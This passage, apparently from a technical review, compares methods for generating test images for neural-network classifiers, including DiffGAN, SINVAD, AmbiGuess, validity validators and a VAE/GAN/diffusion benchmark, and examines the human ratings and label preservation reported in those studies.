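The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because a larger share of the mismatches then come from the generator. If the generator draws the wrong digit once in 1,000 images and the classifier misclassifies digits equally often, the generator causes about half of the mismatches. If retraining cuts the classifier's error rate to one in 10,000, the generator causes about ten in every eleven.

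### Two networks that disagree

Comparing two networks, as CIT4DNN does, needs no expected label, because if they disagree about an image with a single correct class, at least one must be wrong. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches specifically for images on which networks disagree.

They assume that the tester has no access to the classifiers' training data, so they trained a GAN on the test images and on altered copies, for example rotated or blurred ones. The search starts from 100 random latent vectors and improves them with a genetic algorithm that has two goals. One is variety, measured by how much an image differs from the disagreements already found. The other is *divergence*:

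$$D(z) = \|Y_1 - Y_2\| + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the predicted classes differ}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two networks' lists of class probabilities for the image made from z. Suppose there are two classes, and the networks output (0.95, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.40) for one image. The distance is 0.49, although both choose the first class. For another image, they output (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The distance is only 0.14, but the answers differ, so the score is 1.14. The extra point always ranks a disagreement above an agreement, because two outputs with the same top class are less than 1 apart.

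Both divergence and variety matter in DiffGAN's search. On one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, searching for both found 80,700 disagreements in an hour. Searching for divergence alone found 109,146, but they were much more alike, and searching for variety alone found only 14,538. In the same amount of time, DiffGAN found on average about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a tool that alters existing images.

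Three evaluators then judged samples of these images, deciding by majority whether each was valid. They accepted between 80 and 91 per cent of DiffGAN's MNIST images, depending on the pair of classifiers, and 71 and 78 per cent for two CIFAR-10 pairs. Under the MNIST instructions, an even blend of two digits was invalid. The rule is sensible for this oracle, since a disagreement over such a blend doesn't prove that either network is wrong.

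Aghababaeyan and colleagues also paid a labelling company to assign a digit, or "invalid", to 1,200 of DiffGAN's MNIST images for each pair. The company rejected at most 34 images per pair (3 per cent), whereas the evaluators had rejected 9 to 20 per cent. The two groups saw images from different runs, but the gap suggests that people who have to name a digit will do so even for an image that others would reject as a blend.

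The company's labels show which network was right. In every pair, the second network was slightly more accurate on the real test images. The last three columns give shares of 1,000 disagreements.

| How the networks differ | Accuracy on real test images | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 99.26% and 99.50% | 12.1% | 74.2% | 13.7% |
| Training data | 99.09% and 99.55% | 28.5% | 62.0% | 9.5% |
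| Optimiser | 97.04% and 98.93% | 19.8% | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| Training settings | 98.85% and 99.33% | 29.8% | 59.2% | 11.0% |

A tester who took the more accurate network's answer as correct would mislabel 26 to 41 per cent of these images. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a good way to choose images for labelling, but people still have to label them.

It also misses mistakes that both networks share. The first pair misclassified 74 and 50 of the 10,000 real test images and disagreed on 82, so both were wrong on at least 21 images. A search for disagreement would have missed any image on which they gave the same wrong answer.

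Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the labelled disagreements to train a program that predicts which network to trust on a given image. For the first pair of networks, it chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when trained on DRfuzz's images. If the test images had the same proportions as the labelled samples, always choosing the second network would have been right about three quarters of the time.

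### What people saw in SINVAD's images

Kang and colleagues asked people about SINVAD's boundary images to test whether SINVAD searches among realistic images, not to label them. They reasoned that a search over pixels can exploit quirks of the network and leave the digit looking the same to people, while a search confined to realistic images has to change the digit itself, so its boundary images should confuse people as well as the network.

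They ran the study as follows:

1. Take a real image, say a 7, and let SINVAD turn it into an image on the classifier's decision boundary. If the two most likely classes are then 7 and 9, the 7 is the *source* and the 9 is the *target*.
2. Start again from the same 7 and make two more images on the boundary between the same classes, using the pixel attacks FGSM and C&W.
3. Repeat this for 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a related collection from which they used handwritten letters.
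4. Ask about 300 people per dataset to rate 33 images each: ten from each of the three methods and three real ones. For each image, they rate its resemblance to the source and to the target from 1 to 5.

The *confusion score* of a rating is

$$5 - |\text{target} - \text{source}|$$

If a person gives the 7 a score of 5 and the 9 a score of 1, they aren't confused, and the confusion score is 1. If they give both a 3, the confusion score is 5, the maximum. Each boundary image received about 30 ratings.

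Of the four images for each seed (the real one and three generated from it), SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55 per cent of cases on MNIST and 58 per cent on EMNIST, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Its lead over FGSM, the next most confusing method, was small to medium but statistically significant on both datasets. People also rated SINVAD's images more evenly between source and target, whereas the pixel attacks' images stayed closer to the source. Sometimes the real image was the most confusing, and some of those images were hard to read.

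Static would also score high for confusion, because it resembles neither class. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings and called the sum *acceptability*. They also measured how long people took to answer.

| | Real | C&W | FGSM | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, MNIST | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
| Acceptability, EMNIST | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| Seconds per image, MNIST | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
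| Seconds per image, EMNIST | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

The acceptability of SINVAD's images doesn't differ significantly from that of real images. Static would score about 2, so most of SINVAD's images can't be meaningless. But acceptability doesn't distinguish a clear 7, which scores 5 + 1 = 6, from an image that looks only moderately like each of the two digits, which scores 3 + 3 = 6. Nobody asked whether the image was a proper digit. The response times are consistent with the confusion scores, though the difference between SINVAD and FGSM is tiny and is significant only on MNIST.

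The confusion score measures how unsure each rater is, not how much raters disagree with each other. If half the raters saw an obvious 7 and the other half an obvious 9, every rating would have a confusion score of 1, the lowest possible.

The study is good evidence that SINVAD makes recognisable images that people find ambiguous. But a tester looking for failures needs images with a clear label. Images from the pixel attacks more often kept a clear label, so it is easier to tell when a classifier gets them wrong, even though their noise is unlikely to occur in ordinary use.

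### Ten people and two classifiers

Suppose ten people label a boundary image, and five say it is a 4 while five say it is a 9. Classifier A gives each digit a probability of 0.5, which matches the people's labels exactly, so its uncertainty is correct. Classifier B gives 0.99 to "9" and 0.01 to "4". Its answer isn't clearly wrong, because half the people also chose 9, but its confidence is unjustified.

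Now suppose that all ten people read a 9. Classifier B is right and classifier A's hesitation is a weakness, but the image is no longer borderline for people. This is the dilemma of boundary testing, since a classifier's indecision is a fault only on images that people don't find borderline. On average, Mimicry's MNIST images are closer to the case where people are undecided.

A tester can handle both cases by scoring the classifier against a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class instead of naming one. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses the log-loss as its main score. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to each person's answer, averaged over the people, and lower is better.

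| People's answers | Classifier A (0.5 and 0.5) | Classifier B (0.01 and 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Five read 4, five read 9 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| All ten read 9 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| All ten read 4 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

When the people split evenly, no classifier can score below 0.69, so A's score is the best possible and B is overconfident. Ordinary accuracy would not show this, because it counts B as correct on half of the people's answers.

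Soft labels need more people. If five out of ten people read a 4, the share in the wider population could be between about 19 and 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rules out B's 1 per cent but can't show whether A should have answered 0.5 or 0.7. With 50 people split evenly, the range narrows to between 36 and 64 per cent. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 test set, has about 50 labels per image, and according to *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), they are unanimous for more than 80 per cent of the images. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reports that asking each person for probabilities instead of a single answer approximates CIFAR-10H with far fewer people.

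### Making ambiguous images on purpose

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input *truly ambiguous* if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct. Whether an input is truly ambiguous depends on the task, whereas a decision boundary belongs to one classifier. A well-trained classifier's boundary should run through the ambiguous inputs. If it runs elsewhere, the inputs between the boundary and the ambiguous region are clear images that the classifier gets wrong. A boundary image that people find easy to classify therefore shows the tester where to look for failures on clear images.

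A system should detect when an image is ambiguous and, for example, ask a person. Testing this requires ambiguous images, which are rare in ordinary datasets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. The others were invalid or just hard for the classifier.

Their tool, AmbiGuess, makes such images without consulting the system under test:

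1. For each pair of classes, train an autoencoder on those two classes only, so that a path between them can't pass through a third.
2. During training, push the two classes into separate clusters in a two-dimensional latent space, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a nearly empty gap between them.
3. Use the discriminator, the network that enforces the clusters, to score how well a latent point fits each class. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 become a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4.
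4. Divide the gap into cells and drop those whose centre clearly favours one class. Sample most often from cells where a small step changes the image a lot, which increases variety.
5. Decode the points and keep the images whose two probabilities are close. For the test sets, they may differ by at most 0.25.

Weiss and colleagues made 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained four kinds of classifier on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous MNIST test images, the classifiers' top answer was correct 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected for an even split. Their top two answers were the two intended digits for 95 per cent of the images. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 51 and 87 per cent.

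This shows that classifiers can learn the labels, but not that people would agree with them, because the training images came from the same generators. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits ranked the two intended digits highest for just 32 per cent of the images. The classifiers trained on generated images also gave more spread-out probabilities than the labels. Their average entropy, a measure of this spread, was 1.22 on MNIST. A split between two classes has an entropy of at most 1 (in bits), so they gave some probability to other digits too.

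Weiss and colleagues checked 300 images per dataset themselves and judged few of the digits to be bad. Many of the Fashion-MNIST images overlay two items, such as a shoe and a bag, a combination nobody would see in real life. They leave a study with independent raters to future work.

### Which monitors notice ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues used these images to test 16 *supervisors*, which are programs that warn when a network's answer may be unreliable. The table shows results for four of them on MNIST. Each number is the probability that the supervisor gives a randomly chosen problem image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "invalid" images are pictures of clothing.

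| Supervisor and what it measures | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy: spread of the output probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble entropy: the same for 20 networks together | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MDSA: unusual activity inside the classifier | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder: error in reconstructing the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

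The simplest supervisor, which uses only the classifier's probabilities, is among the best at detecting ambiguous inputs. MDSA does well on every other kind of problem but gives ambiguous digits lower suspicion scores than ordinary ones. A developer who tested it only on corrupted and adversarial images would miss this weakness. The difference between the two supervisors may be smaller in practice, because the classifiers in the experiment were trained on ambiguous images and MDSA flags images that differ from the training data.

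### Soft labels from networks and from people

Later work suggests caution about soft labels from a network. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, examined Ambiguous-MNIST, an older dataset of images made by mixing the latent vectors of two digits in a VAE. Its labels come from a classifier's probabilities. They recruited 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image.

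The majority label changed for about 33 per cent of the images, compared with about 3 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits. Everyone agreed on the label for 19 per cent of these supposedly ambiguous images. On images where people disagreed, LeNet trained on the original labels matched 88 per cent of those labels but only 56 per cent of people's majority labels. Training on people's soft labels raised its match with the majority labels to 65 per cent and brought its probabilities much closer to people's.

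Weiss and colleagues had already criticised Ambiguous-MNIST because 37 per cent of its images have an unambiguous label, and AmbiGuess's labels may well be better. But a network also derives these labels from a latent space, and an image halfway between two clusters may not look halfway between two digits.

### A language model as judge

Detect relies on a vision-language model to label its boundary images. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checked this kind of judge against people. The systems under test are also vision-language models, which answer questions about photographs or match captions to them. VLTest edits the photograph's latent codes, rewords the text, or does both. Filters first remove edits that look likely to change the correct answer.

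If the system's answer changes, the judge, Llama-4-Maverick, is called twice. In the first call, it is given the original input, the correct answer to that input, and the edited input, and it decides whether that answer still holds, has changed, or no longer makes sense. It isn't shown the system's output, so the output can't influence this decision. In the second call, it decides whether the output is correct. It can abstain in either call.

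Of 148,314 changed answers, the judge confirmed 81.7 per cent as failures. In another 14.8 per cent, the edit had changed the correct answer. When VLTest edited only the photograph, the judge confirmed 86 to 92 per cent, so after filtering, the seed's answer usually remains correct for this kind of edit. Human labellers agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 per cent of the sampled failures, depending on the task and the kind of edit. Roughly three quarters of the changed answers were therefore real failures, not counting any that the judge wrongly rejected.

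For questions about photographs, VLTest starts by accepting every answer that at least four of ten annotators gave. Under this rule, both "4" and "9" would be correct for the image that split ten people evenly, and neither classifier A nor classifier B would fail. The judge checks only the answer, so B's 99 per cent confidence wouldn't affect the result.

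## How realistic the tests are compared with other methods

Testers became interested in generators partly because changing pixels can make images unrealistic. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran three tools that alter existing MNIST and SVHN images. A VAE, rather than a person, classed 42 per cent of the resulting tests as invalid on average, including every test from one of the tools, DeepConcolic. Later evidence suggests that the VAE was too strict with altered pixels.

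### Three ways to measure realism

FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, describes a generator better than it describes tests. Researchers usually compute it on random samples, before a search selects the unusual ones. Weißl and colleagues' digit generator has an excellent FID, yet when Merabishvili and colleagues used it without truncation, people rejected more than half of the misclassified digits. Computing FID on the tests would require thousands of images, because it fits a bell curve to 2,048 features. A hundred tests can vary in at most 99 directions, so the fitted curve would have no width in any of the others.

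An automatic validator scores one image at a time. DAIV, published by Dola and colleagues in 2021, passes the image through a VAE that outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel, then calculates how probable the original image is under that output. To set a threshold, the tester supplies a second dataset of certainly invalid images, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the value that best separates the two sets. SelfOracle, a validator first built for self-driving cars, scores images by reconstruction error alone and needs no invalid images. It fits a curve to the errors on the training images, and the tester sets the threshold by choosing what share of those images it may reject.

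DAIV's threshold separates digits from clothing almost perfectly, but a tester has the harder task of separating a legible 5 from an illegible one. Density can mislead even on the easier task. Dola and colleagues point out that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own animals and vehicles.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of validity, but they cost money and raters disagree. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), studies also measure how far each test is from its seed, or show example images. Distance from the seed is a poor measure of realism because a newly drawn, natural-looking 9 can be far from its seed, while a copy of the seed with faint, unnatural speckles is close to it.

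### Using one VAE to judge another

A validator is least informative about images from a generator like itself. Suppose a VAE decodes a latent vector halfway between a 4 and a 9 into an image of ordinary pen strokes on a black background. If the validator is a second VAE trained on the same digits, it can reproduce those strokes, so it reconstructs the image with low error and accepts it. The low error shows that the image is made of familiar parts, which is true of almost anything the first VAE can generate.

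The argument becomes fully circular if the same VAE is used both to guide the search and to judge the result. Dola and colleagues added their validator's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, and kept only images that passed the threshold. Their method still changes pixels, but every test it produces is valid by definition. They report 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, but they measured validity with the same VAE that guided the search.

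### Riccio and Tonella's comparison

Riccio and Tonella used both validators and people to check images from all three families of tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, though DLFuzz only adds slight noise. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations (by Dunn and colleagues) work inside a generator. DeepJanus redraws digits from curves.

Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN. For ImageNet, four of the tools produced 20 misclassified images of pizza each. DeepJanus wasn't used for ImageNet because it needs a curve model of the object, and none exists for pizza. Two of 220 crowd workers looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

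In the table, "valid" is a share of the images on which the workers agreed, and "label kept" is a share of the valid ones. The last column gives the number of images that both workers confirmed as failures, calculated from these shares.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid | Label kept | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore (pixels) | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz (pixels) | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
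| | SINVAD (latent) | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| | Feature Perturbations (latent) | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus (curves) | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| | SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
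| | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| | SINVAD | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

Judged by the validity column alone, latent search does well on digits, but DLFuzz, which adds a little noise to images, matches or beats both latent tools on every dataset. DeepXplore does worse because some of its lighting changes turned images almost completely white or black.

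Preserving the original label is a bigger problem for the latent tools. On MNIST, nearly all their images were proper digits, but only a little over half were still 5s. This is consistent with the study in which people found SINVAD's boundary images confusing. The search has to change the handwriting itself, and the easiest change often produces a different digit.

The SVHN figures need some caution. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, which can hardly turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of its valid images lost their label. Some of the original house numbers were probably hard to read at 32 by 32 pixels, and Riccio and Tonella report no ratings of untouched photographs for comparison. But poor photographs can't explain why SINVAD kept only 9 per cent of its labels, since DeepXplore kept 79 per cent. SINVAD generated convincing house numbers that showed a different digit.

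### Why the latent tools produced invalid images

On ImageNet, the two latent tools, Feature Perturbations and SINVAD, both generated images with BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN. People accepted all 20 of the Feature Perturbations images. They agreed on only ten of SINVAD's, and rejected four of those as incoherent patchworks. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The generator's quality can't explain it, because both tools used BigGAN, but they searched it differently.

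Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD went wrong because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it didn't keep the values inside the generator within the range seen in training. That would also explain why Feature Perturbations kept far more labels on SVHN. It wouldn't explain why people rejected 14 of the 75 Feature Perturbations images they agreed on there, and only 7 of SINVAD's 74. The reason may be that the two methods used different generators. Feature Perturbations used a GAN design made for MNIST and retrained on house numbers, which may have drawn them less well.

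The perfect ImageNet score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 20 images. With 20 successes out of 20, the true rate could be as low as 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. All 20 images were meant to be pizzas, which are probably easier to generate realistically because they have no fixed outline or arrangement of toppings.

### How often validators agreed with people

On average across tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Their detailed counts, added up over the three datasets in the table, are less favourable.

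| Family | Invalid to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle | Valid to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel tools | 39 | 10 / 0 | 334 | 155 / 61 |
| Latent tools | 26 | 0 / 0 | 343 | 11 / 0 |
| DeepJanus | 30 | 30 / 29 | 142 | 50 / 46 |

Neither validator detected any of the 26 invalid images from the latent tools, which is an example of the circularity. Both also rejected many good images from the other families. DeepXplore's digits often have a background that isn't quite black, which people ignore but which was absent from the VAEs' training data. DeepJanus's house numbers are black and white, so the validators rejected nearly all of them, whether or not they were legible.

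A validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people more often than SelfOracle or DAIV did. On MNIST it would have agreed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for SelfOracle and 67 per cent for DAIV. On SVHN the figures, in the same order, are 81, 76 and 70 per cent. On ImageNet, both SelfOracle and DAIV accepted everything. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of the photographs, from which a VAE learns so many small features that it can reconstruct almost any picture.

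These counts also undermine the 42 per cent figure that started the discussion, which came from the validator DAIV. People agreed with only 10 of DAIV's 165 rejections of images from DeepXplore and DLFuzz. Pixel tools do produce invalid tests, but probably far fewer than that figure suggests. DeepConcolic might be an exception, since Riccio and Tonella didn't include it.

Validators improve when people help to train them. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on 13 measures that compare an edited image with its original, using images that people had marked as valid or invalid. With the same training labels, the classifier was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on a VAE's reconstruction error. In one of their datasets, a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow to images of power-line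 equipment, and only 54 per cent of the edits were valid. In their full method, a person labels an image whenever the classifier's confidence is low. This method reached 96 per cent accuracy on the power-line dataset after people had labelled about a fifth of the images, but it needed labels for almost half of the CIFAR-10 images to do as well.

### Newer comparisons

Later human studies also found that latent search often produces images that no longer match their intended label. Maryam and colleagues ran the same kind of survey and kept latent values within their training range. When they used a VAE with the larger mutation step, both assessors confirmed 36 of 99 failures on MNIST and 8 of 66 on SVHN, where SINVAD had a similarly poor result. When they searched BigGAN for misclassified pizzas, 44 of 99 failures were confirmed, so the perfect score of Feature Perturbations doesn't hold for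 every search of that generator. Neither this study nor the truncation study included a pixel-based tool.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares SINVAD with DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN, which come from other families, but without human raters. It measures how far each test is from its seed using LPIPS, a distance based on image features, and treats tests with a low distance as natural. DeepHunter changes brightness, geometry and pixels, and DeepFault changes pixels to activate suspicious neurons. AdvGAN trains a network to produce a pattern that it adds to the image, so it uses a generator but doesn't search a latent space.

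| Distance from seed (LPIPS) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| AdvGAN | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DeepHunter | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

SINVAD's images are closer to the seed than DeepHunter's on MNIST but much further from it on the two photographic datasets. Measuring distance from the seed is unfair to a tool that redraws the whole image, but the ImageNet result is a real failure. SINVAD's VAE couldn't handle 300 by 300 pixel images and produced invalid ones, some of them plain black. All of these were counted as misclassified, which gave SINVAD a perfect success rate.

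The most favourable comparison for latent search comes from the 2025 study that introduced ARGUS, whose raters found its images far more realistic than those from pixel-based tools. This doesn't contradict Riccio and Tonella's results, because ARGUS's raters judged how natural the images looked, while Riccio and Tonella's crowd workers judged what the images showed, and a speckled 5 can look artificial but still be easy to recognise as a 5.

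A vision-language model can also rate realism. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used one to score 50 ways of altering or generating images, on a scale up to 18. Sharpening and changes of brightness or contrast were among the most realistic. DCGAN, an early type of GAN, and the pixel attack FGSM were among the least. None of the methods involved a latent search, but the results show that using a generator doesn't guarantee realism and that some pixel changes look natural. The scores are rough, since rewording the instructions changed them by 2.8 points on average. The model's mean scores for three datasets differed from people's by about 1.2 points on average, but this doesn't show that the scores matched for individual images.

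### How large the gain is

On MNIST, latent search produces a share of recognisable images almost 20 percentage points higher than DeepXplore, which changes pixels heavily. Its share is no higher than that of methods that add slight noise or model digits well with curves. On house numbers, latent search beats DeepXplore by 4 to 13 points but does worse than slight noise. It beats DeepJanus there by at least 20 points, because curves model colour photographs poorly. In Weißl and colleagues' ratings, Mimicry, which uses a newer generator, also scored higher than DeepJanus. For larger photographs, people judged only 20 pizza images per tool, and they accepted all the images from both the best latent tool and the best pixel tool.

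The gain in how natural the images look is probably larger, at least on small images, but the evidence comes mainly from ten raters in a study by ARGUS's own developers. The drawback is that the generated images may no longer match their labels. In Riccio and Tonella's study, 50 to 56 per cent of the latent tools' apparent failures on MNIST were confirmed, compared with 69 to 98 per cent for the other tools. A tester who only wants confirmed mistakes would do better with DLFuzz, though its images contain artificial noise.

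Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two approaches by using a generator to make new images, filtering out the invalid ones, and then searching for failures around the rest with imperceptible pixel changes. These pixel changes would rarely alter an image's correct label, and the tests would no longer be limited to images close to existing photographs. However, the tests would mostly reveal sensitivity to noise, and the filtering would need people because neither validator caught any of the latent tools' invalid images.

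## Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models as test generators

Each tool in the previous section pairs its own generator with its own search, so if one tool produces more legible digits than another, either part could be the reason. In 2024, Maryam and colleagues held the search constant by running the same genetic algorithm on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They used five tasks, one each from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and two from ImageNet (teddy bears and pizzas).

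A *diffusion model* is trained by adding noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and learning to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The benchmark used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which does this in the latent space of an autoencoder and follows a *prompt*, a text description of the desired image. The tester searches over the starting noise, which consists of 16,384 numbers, compared with 400 to 1,024 latent coordinates for the VAEs in the benchmark and 100 or 128 for the GANs.

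### One search for all three

The fitness score is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means a misclassification. From each seed that the classifier labels correctly, the search works as follows:

1. Make 25 slightly different copies of the seed's latent vector.
2. Decode them, run the classifier and compute the scores.
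3. If any score is negative, return the image with the lowest score and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores. Make 15 children by joining parts of two survivors, adding noise, and clamping the result to the range seen in training.
5. Return to step 2, for at most 250 rounds.

The noise is a standard normal sample multiplied by a step size δ. δ doubles if the best score is the same as in the previous round and returns to its starting value when the score improves. For each generator, Maryam and colleagues tried starting values of a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range of its latent values across 1,000 seeds.

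Both starting values of δ are small. If a GAN's 100 latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, they have a standard deviation of 1 and a range of about 8.8 over 1,000 seeds, so δ starts at about 0.009 or 0.0009. The search relies on doubling δ to make larger moves, but δ can't grow while every round brings even a slight improvement. This is probably why the small step rarely succeeded on MNIST, where the VAE found failures from only 4 of 99 seeds and the GAN from only 8 before the budget ran out.

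### From a hundred seeds to usable tests

Two people judged each misclassified image, as in Riccio and Tonella's study, and 364 paid assessors took part in total. For ImageNet, they could choose the expected class, one of eight classes that the classifier often predicted, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects".

The table follows 100 seeds per generator. An image counts as valid only if both assessors accepted it. The "label kept" columns give the usable tests, which are valid images that still show the expected class but that the classifier gets wrong.

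| Task | Generator | Seeds classified correctly | Misclassified, large step | Valid, large step | Label kept, large step | Label kept, small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 2 |
| | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 15 |
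| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 39 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 | 36 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 65 |

With the large step, nearly every search ended in a misclassification, so the number of misclassifications barely distinguishes the generators. They differ much more in their losses before and after the search. On the digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, the GAN produced the most usable tests, but its lead over the VAE could easily be due to chance on both. The diffusion model led on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks, by margins too large to be due to chance.

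Maryam and colleagues' table shows that the diffusion model preserved about seven times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10 (37 versus 5). They write that it preserved up to 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

Most of the VAE's ImageNet seeds were unusable from the start. Nine of its 14 usable teddy bear seeds became usable tests, a higher share than for the GAN or the diffusion model, though these seeds were probably easy photographs. The GAN's losses came later, when people judged its 85 misclassified images. They accepted 71 as pictures of something, but only 23 as teddy bears.

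### When a smaller step changes the order

On SVHN, the GAN had 15 usable tests at the large step and the diffusion model had 4. At the small step, the diffusion model had 15 and the GAN had 5. The VAE also moved ahead of the GAN at the small step, with 7, although a difference of two tests means little.

The diffusion model's two SVHN runs started from the same 95 seeds. The small step found fewer misclassifications than the large one, 66 instead of 95, but more of them were house numbers that people still read as intended, 15 compared with 4. Even if no seed gave a usable test in both runs, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation across all the generators. That fits most of the table, but SVHN with the diffusion model looks like an exception.

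On MNIST, the diffusion model also produced the most usable tests at the small step, with 6 against the GAN's 5 and the VAE's 2. All three generators did badly at that step, and a tester would choose the large step, which raised the GAN's yield from 5 to 42.

### Blur, smoothness, conditioning and pretraining

The VAE lost most of its ImageNet seeds because its reconstructions were blurred, but the few that remained needed very little searching. With the large step, the VAE needed 1.4 rounds on average to produce a misclassified teddy bear, compared with 6.6 for the diffusion model and 26 for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues credit the VAE's smooth latent space, in which changing the vector directly affects the image. Blur may be a simpler explanation, since a small change is enough to make a classifier mislabel a seed it barely recognises. Smoothness may still help, because the VAE also needed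 fewer rounds than the GAN on MNIST (63 against 107), where blur was hardly a problem.

Conditioning should help to preserve labels. The GANs receive the class as a separate input, which stays fixed while the search changes the latent vector, and Stable Diffusion's prompt also stays fixed. The benchmark's VAEs receive no class. Among valid MNIST images, 63 per cent of the GAN's still showed the expected digit, compared with 49 per cent of the VAE's. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The GAN's teddy bears also show that fixing the class label doesn't guarantee that the image will still match it.

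For Stable Diffusion, the *guidance scale* sets how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues report using 3.5 to make seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say this choice promotes adherence to the label during mutation, but they also say a higher value ties the image more closely to the prompt, so their reason would fit if the two values were swapped. If the printed values are right, the image changes as soon as the search begins, even before any mutation, and drifts away from the requested class. That could explain why the diffusion model found so many failures with the small step on MNIST, 44 from 87 seeds, and why people accepted only 20 of them as digits.

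Pretraining probably matters most on photographs. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge, varied collection of images before Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it on each of the benchmark's datasets for five epochs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates tests from written requirements, likewise uses a pretrained model, the newer Flux, because developers can train a text-to-image model once on general data and then adapt it to a particular domain with little further training.

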